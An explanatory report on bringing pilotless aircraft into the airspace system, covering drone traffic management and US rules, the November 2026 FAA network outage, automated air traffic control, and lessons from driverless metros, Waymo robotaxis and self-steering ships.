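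Delivery drones would overwhelm air traffic control by voice radio. If 300 drones over a city each required ten seconds of conversation every ten minutes, they would fill five radio channels continuously. Companies and regulators therefore want a separate digital system in which computers exchange flight plans.

Suppose a parcel drone is due to cross a park between 10:02 and 10:04, at 200 to 300 feet. Its operator sends this block of space and time to a traffic service. Another company requests an overlapping block, and its computer receives a conflict alert and delays its flight by two minutes. This is called strategic deconfliction. During the flight, the service checks that each drone stays within its block, a process called conformance monitoring. If a headwind makes the first drone late, the service warns the second operator, and detect and avoid is the last protection.

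The system can handle many drones because no controller has to speak to each one. But it works only for aircraft that take part. A rescue helicopter landing in the park may not have filed anything, and its pilot may not be able to see a small drone. The two systems also meet at airports, where a delivery drone, a helicopter and an airliner may all need the same few miles of airspace.

A cargo aircraft flying from Denver to Chicago would share runways with airliners at both ends, so joining the existing system is the more realistic choice for now. Digital planning could still help by giving controllers, before take-off, the route each aircraft would follow if it lost its control link. An air taxi falls between a cargo aircraft and a drone, because it flies low like a drone but may land at a major airport.

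### The rules in December 2026

Part 108, the main US rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight, was not yet final at the start of December 2026. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, and the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final version since July 2026. The legal deadline was 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule would replace case-by-case permission with general requirements for low-altitude drones, but it would not cover pilotless airliners.

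The dispute is mostly about whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) describes a proposal that would normally give a drone priority over a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position. The drone would have to give way around busy airports, over the most densely populated areas, and to any aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. More than half of the original comments concerned these provisions. Critics object to making a pilot yield to a drone, and to rules that change from place to place. The FAA's approach gives pilots a reason to fit a transmitter, but a glider pilot without one would have to avoid a drone that may be too small to see in time.

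GAO auditors found in February that the FAA lacked a detailed plan for how drones and other aircraft would communicate and avoid each other. The mobile phone network is one possible tool. Mondaq's *From Bars To Blue Sky* describes a government trial that can put an app on the phones of up to 2,000 private pilots and test modules on up to 200 drones at a time. The trial has permission to use otherwise restricted frequencies until October 2029.

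Europe's version of digital traffic management is called U-space, and its rules have applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a country has chosen to designate. There, drone operators must use approved services that identify their drones, authorise each flight and warn of other traffic. Crewed aircraft that enter without air traffic control must make their position visible electronically, whereas the US proposal would take away their priority if they did not.

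The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets international aviation standards. It has dealt first with remotely piloted aircraft that cross borders under instrument flight rules, in much the same airspace as airliners. Its licensing standards for remote pilots took effect in 2022, and its standards for operations, airworthiness and the control link were due to apply from 26 November 2026. These standards assume that a remote pilot is in charge, so they offer little help with aircraft that make their own decisions. IFATCA found no ICAO standards for automatic emergency systems on ordinary aircraft.

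### A router in Arkansas

Ground pilots and digital traffic services depend on communications networks. On 13 November 2026, a fault in one such network stopped departures across the United States.

A technician from the contractor L3Harris installed a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, which sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line. Nobody had noticed a defect in the main fibre-optic line. Older equipment then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The problem spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, but the FAA's head told Congress that it was "a bad installation".

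The FAA stopped departures from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Airlines cancelled some 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all landed safely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* notes that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Controllers used those to guide the aircraft down.

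If a tenth of those aircraft had been remotely piloted, 350 ground pilots would have needed their control links and a way to reach controllers at the same time. The links might have survived if they ran over a separate satellite network, but could have failed with the radar if they shared the damaged lines. A fully autonomous aircraft could have kept flying and landed without any link, but it would still have needed a place in the queue for a runway. More autonomy on board therefore makes an aircraft less dependent on the network for control, but not for coordination with other aircraft.

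A backup helps only if it keeps working when the primary system fails, as NATS found in 2023. In Dallas in September 2025, two cut cables disabled both the primary and secondary data paths for radar and radio, according to an airline executive quoted in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. Flights at the city's two main airports stopped for about five hours.

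Navigation signals can also fail. In May 2026, an air ambulance in New Mexico lost GPS during military jamming, and its crew asked controllers for headings. A controller asked the military to stop the jamming, and the crew then received clearance for a visual approach. The aircraft crashed, killing all four people aboard. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that investigators have not determined the cause, so it is unclear whether having pilots aboard helped. But a ground pilot would have needed good cameras and a working link to fly a visual approach, and Garmin's Autoland relies on satellite navigation to land.

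### How much of a controller's work a computer could do

If controllers' attention limits the number of pilotless aircraft, automating some of their work is an obvious answer. Software already predicts conflicts and warns controllers. Computers suit this task because 20 aircraft form 190 pairs, and a program can check every pair each second. The FAA has also begun introducing an AI tool called SMART. Its maker denied any connection with the November failure, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

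Deciding what to do is less clear-cut than finding a conflict. The FAA's order for controllers requires them, in *Section 1. Introduction*, to use their "best judgment" in situations the order doesn't cover. When storms close half a sector, a controller may have to weigh one aircraft's low fuel against another's sick passenger while a third crew refuses to fly through a gap in the clouds. A general AI model might handle much of this if it proved reliable enough.

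In *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, NASA researchers Prinzel, Krois and colleagues describe two visions for air traffic management. In the FAA's vision for 2035, companies outside the agency provide some traffic services. NASA's vision for 2050 is built on highly automated, distributed systems. The researchers still expect people to manage the safety data. They list several unsolved problems, including how to certify autonomy, how one person can control several vehicles, and how to guard against behaviour that emerges only when many systems interact.

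Morris and Young argued in *On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System* (2012) that automation also moves risk to new places. They borrow the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling, in which a small slip quickly becomes an accident because nothing absorbs it. Perrow thought the airways were much less tightly coupled than aircraft. Morris and Young expected digital traffic control to make the airways more tightly coupled. Their chart is based on judgement rather than measurement, but one router disrupting 17 control centres is the kind of failure they had in mind.

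Automation could allow more aircraft into a sector than a human controller could manage if the computer failed. If a controller can handle 15 aircraft and a computer can handle 45, the controller can take over from a failed computer when the sector holds 15 aircraft, but not when it holds 45. Designers would then need a second, independent computer, or enough space between aircraft for all of them to fly safely without instructions for several minutes while controllers thinned out the traffic.

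Engineers could start by running such a computer beside working controllers without letting it send instructions. They could compare its decisions with the controllers' during storms, lost links and equipment failures, and simulate how the traffic would have moved if pilots had followed the computer's decisions. They would also need to switch it off without warning in a simulator while it was handling 15 aircraft, then 20, then 30, to find the number at which controllers can no longer regain control of the traffic.

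## What driverless trains, cars and ships had to change

Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves since the line opened in 1968. An operator in each cab still closes the doors and presses a pair of buttons, and the train then accelerates, keeps its distance from the one ahead and stops at the next platform. The metro that opened in Lille in 1983 used machinery that did much the same job, but its designers had planned the track and stations for trains without drivers.

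If other transport followed that pattern, the pace of automation would depend mainly on system redesign, as Harris expects for single-pilot airliners, and less on the machine's ability. Cars are the hardest test of this idea, because Waymo's robotaxis drive on streets that nobody rebuilt for them.

### Metros without drivers

Rails steer a metro train, so its computers control only speed, distance and doors. A driver also looks for people on the track, checks the doors for trapped coats, notices smoke, talks to passengers and gets a broken-down train moving again. On a driverless metro, equipment or other staff must do each of those jobs.

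Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people and other traffic off the tracks of driverless trains. Many stations have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is standing behind them. Vancouver's SkyTrain instead relies on sensors that stop the trains if something falls onto the track. Control centre staff watch cameras, answer passengers over an intercom, and hold or reroute trains. Other staff move around the stations and trains and can unlock a panel to drive a train by hand.

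Paris converted Line 1, its oldest metro line, to driverless operation between 2007 and 2012. The work cost about €600 million, including new trains. The operator, RATP, strengthened the platforms, put doors along them at all 25 stations and installed a new control system, mostly at night so that the line could stay open. For about a year, trains with and without drivers shared the track. The drivers moved to other lines or into new jobs, some supervising the automatic trains.

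The line is less than 17 kilometres long, so the work cost roughly €36 million per kilometre, even though the railway was already closed off and ran only one kind of service. The technology was hardly the obstacle, since Paris had opened a new driverless line in 1998.

When a metro train detects a serious fault, it brakes and waits. That is usually safe, but passengers won't stay on board indefinitely. In July 2014, two failures in a week stopped SkyTrain for hours, one of them after an electrician tripped a breaker at the control centre. Some passengers forced the doors and walked along the elevated track, so no train could safely move there until they were off it. Driverless metros need staff who can reach a stranded train quickly, but a network-wide failure strands every train at once.

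An open main line has level crossings, fallen trees, farm animals and slow freight trains sharing the track with expresses. On Thameslink, which crosses central London, trains have driven themselves through the busiest section since 2018, but a driver stays in the cab. Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains in Western Australia run long distances with nobody aboard, supervised from Perth. The company owns the mines, trains and track, carries no passengers, and runs its trains through country where very few people live. Even with these advantages, it spent about $940 million on the project.

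### Waymo's record on ordinary streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 and now operates about 4,000 cars in 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). In eight areas, teenagers as young as 13 can ride alone if a parent approves.

Waymo's cars steer, brake, decide when to pull out around a parked lorry and choose another street if one is blocked, which is autonomy rather than automation. The streets have no special barriers or signals for them, but Waymo has built a lot to support the cars, including detailed maps, depots, roadside crews and a team of remote assistants. It also limits where and in what conditions they drive (their operational design domain).

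By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas for which Waymo publishes comparisons.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, which means 841 fewer injury crashes over this distance. The difference is largest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

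Human drivers' crash rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upwards because US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, including Kusano and Scanlon.

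Waymo's injury rate would remain below the human rate even under less favourable assumptions. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The comparison also includes miles driven by empty robotaxis, which have no occupants to injure, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Excluding half of Waymo's miles, which is a harsh adjustment, would double its injury rate to 1.34 per million miles. With both adjustments, Waymo's rate would be about half the human rate.

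There is less evidence on the worst crashes. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true average could be as high as about nine, which would make the reduction 85% instead of 95%. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

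An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found broadly similar results. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not make the same calculation for other companies because they don't have to disclose their driverless mileage.

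Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's cars with average traffic. Average traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of good sensors and automatic braking. This objection matters less to a city, where robotaxis replace average driving, than to an airline, where a machine would replace two trained professionals in a modern aircraft. The figures also include little or no driving in snow and don't adjust for the time of day.

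Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a machine can do a skilled job safely in surroundings that nobody rebuilt for it. These objections cannot fully explain such a large gap.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. So many requests arrived together that the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked the streets.

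Waymo's remote assistants give advice, while the car's own software keeps control. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, and that about half the assistants were in the Philippines. Distance doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Waymo (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of a quarter of a second for assistants abroad.

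A staffing level that is sensible in normal conditions can be too low during a power cut. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car needs help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so 25 assistants are busy on average and a staff of 70 is plenty. If the power fails in one city and 800 cars there each start sending a request every five minutes, those cars alone need 80 assistants. The queue then grows until the power returns or somebody takes the cars off the road.

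During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data that city officials cited (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Other accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car may have stopped several times. A 911 dispatcher waited on Waymo's emergency line for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transport authority, found that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

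Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in a post for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as a separate case.

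Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It has also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. At a city hearing in March 2026, it would not say how many extra people it had hired for surges. The fire department wanted to send warnings about areas to avoid straight to Waymo's software, but the company did not commit to this at the hearing.

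Governments have added their own requirements. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state will also penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas now requires a licence and an emergency plan. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).

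The problem has continued. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. San Francisco had another traffic breakdown involving robotaxis on 4 July, and city supervisor Bilal Mahmood submitted a letter of inquiry about it, according to KQED.

### School buses and roadworks

US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In August 2025, Waymo released software that used a new way of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault, which led to 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo corrected the software in November and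 formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo. People in other cars made the same mistake, but the Waymo had stopped correctly before a person gave it bad advice. Robotaxi companies had told a Senate inquiry that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Senator Markey's office cites this case as a reason to doubt that claim. A ground pilot who checks an aircraft's decisions could likewise turn a correct decision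 into a wrong one.

In November 2026, NHTSA began asking whether the software fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo told Reuters that it has had no school-bus citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

Roadworks have exposed a weakness in how Waymo's cars drive. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately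 slowing traffic.

California barred the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Nobody was hurt in those incidents. The injury rates in the table exclude freeways, so they don't show how safe the cars are there. Better staffing wouldn't have solved this problem, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it.

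### Ships that steer themselves

Autopilots have held ships on course for about a century. Newer systems also detect other vessels and steer around them. In 2022, the gas carrier *Prism Courage* steered itself for about half of a 20,000-kilometre voyage from Texas to South Korea, while its crew stayed aboard and supervised.

Steering is a small part of a ship's crew's work. Crews also maintain the engines, check that cargo hasn't shifted, fight fires, handle the ropes in port and rescue people from the water. The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a 15-metre research vessel with nobody aboard, showed how much repairs matter. Its first attempt to cross the Atlantic, in 2021, ended after three days because a mechanical part broke. It reached Canada in 2022, after electrical trouble forced it to stop in the Azores. The navigation software didn't fail on either voyage, but nobody was aboard to repair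 the other faults.

The *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian electric container ship, addresses that problem through changes to both the ship and the route. Its electric motors need less attention than a diesel engine, and it makes short trips between nearby ports, where mechanics can reach it. Its builders planned for it to sail without a crew eventually, but it entered service in 2022 with a crew aboard.

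A ship that loses power in open water can usually drift while someone works out what to do, but near land it may have only minutes before it hits something. In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and hit a bridge about four minutes later, killing six road workers. The people aboard couldn't stop the ship in time, but they sent a warning, and police kept more cars from driving onto the bridge.

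The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under the timetable it agreed in 2025, a voluntary code would come first, in May 2026, followed by several years of gathering experience. A compulsory code would take effect only in January 2032. Until then, the only binding international rules for ships without crews will be older ones that assume people are on board. Negotiators also agreed that every autonomous cargo ship must have a responsible human master, who need not be aboard.

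### What carries over to aircraft

| | Driverless metro | Waymo robotaxi | Self-steering cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine does | Controls speed, stops and doors | Drives the whole trip within a set area | Holds a course and avoids other ships |
| What changed around it | Track, platforms, trains and control centre | Maps, depots, remote support and emergency rules | Very little so far |
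| Where the people work | Control centre, stations and trains | Remote support, depots and roadside crews | Mostly still on board |
| When it stops | Passengers wait for staff | It may block the street | It drifts, which is dangerous near land |

Waymo's experience suggests that autonomous vehicles can enter service before the whole system around them has changed. Its cars were carrying passengers more safely than human drivers well before the company, the city and the state had worked out how to handle a power cut. Much of the redesign came later, in response to problems.

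That order was tolerable because a car could stop when its software couldn't handle a situation. The delayed ambulance shows that stopping can do harm, but most of the stalled cars harmed nobody. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low. US rules require a domestic airline flight to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to another airport if the flight plan calls for one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. The 911 dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold would have used up that final reserve. An airline would therefore have to staff its ground support for the worst hour of the year, or use aircraft that can land safely without help from the ground.

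Crashes are also common enough on the road that a company can learn quickly from driving. Waymo says it was covering more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, so even a few weeks provide a useful comparison. Airliners have about one accident in 630,000 flights. A fleet of 100 pilotless airliners, each making four flights a day, would have to fly for almost 13 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than piloted ones.

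The metro's solution would work best in aviation on short, fixed routes. EHang's sightseeing flights already resemble a metro line, with approved stations and a path that the operator keeps clear. Closing off an air route doesn't require physical barriers, but all other aircraft must be kept out. A cargo flight from Denver to Chicago is more like a train on an open main line, because it encounters other operators' traffic and changing weather along the way.

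The repair problem matters less for aircraft than for ships. A ship may be at sea for weeks, whereas an airliner reaches mechanics after a few hours, and even today's pilots can't repair an engine in flight.

Waymo can also change its cars far faster than an aircraft maker could. The software that drove past school buses reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the correction reached every car by 17 November. Aviation regulators want evidence for each new version, so both faults and corrections would reach aircraft more slowly. Until a correction is ready, an operator can stop using the machine in conditions it handles badly, as Waymo did on freeways while continuing to serve city streets. An air taxi company could cancel its flights in snow and lose a few days' business, but an airline that did the same in Denver would have to cancel much of its winter schedule.
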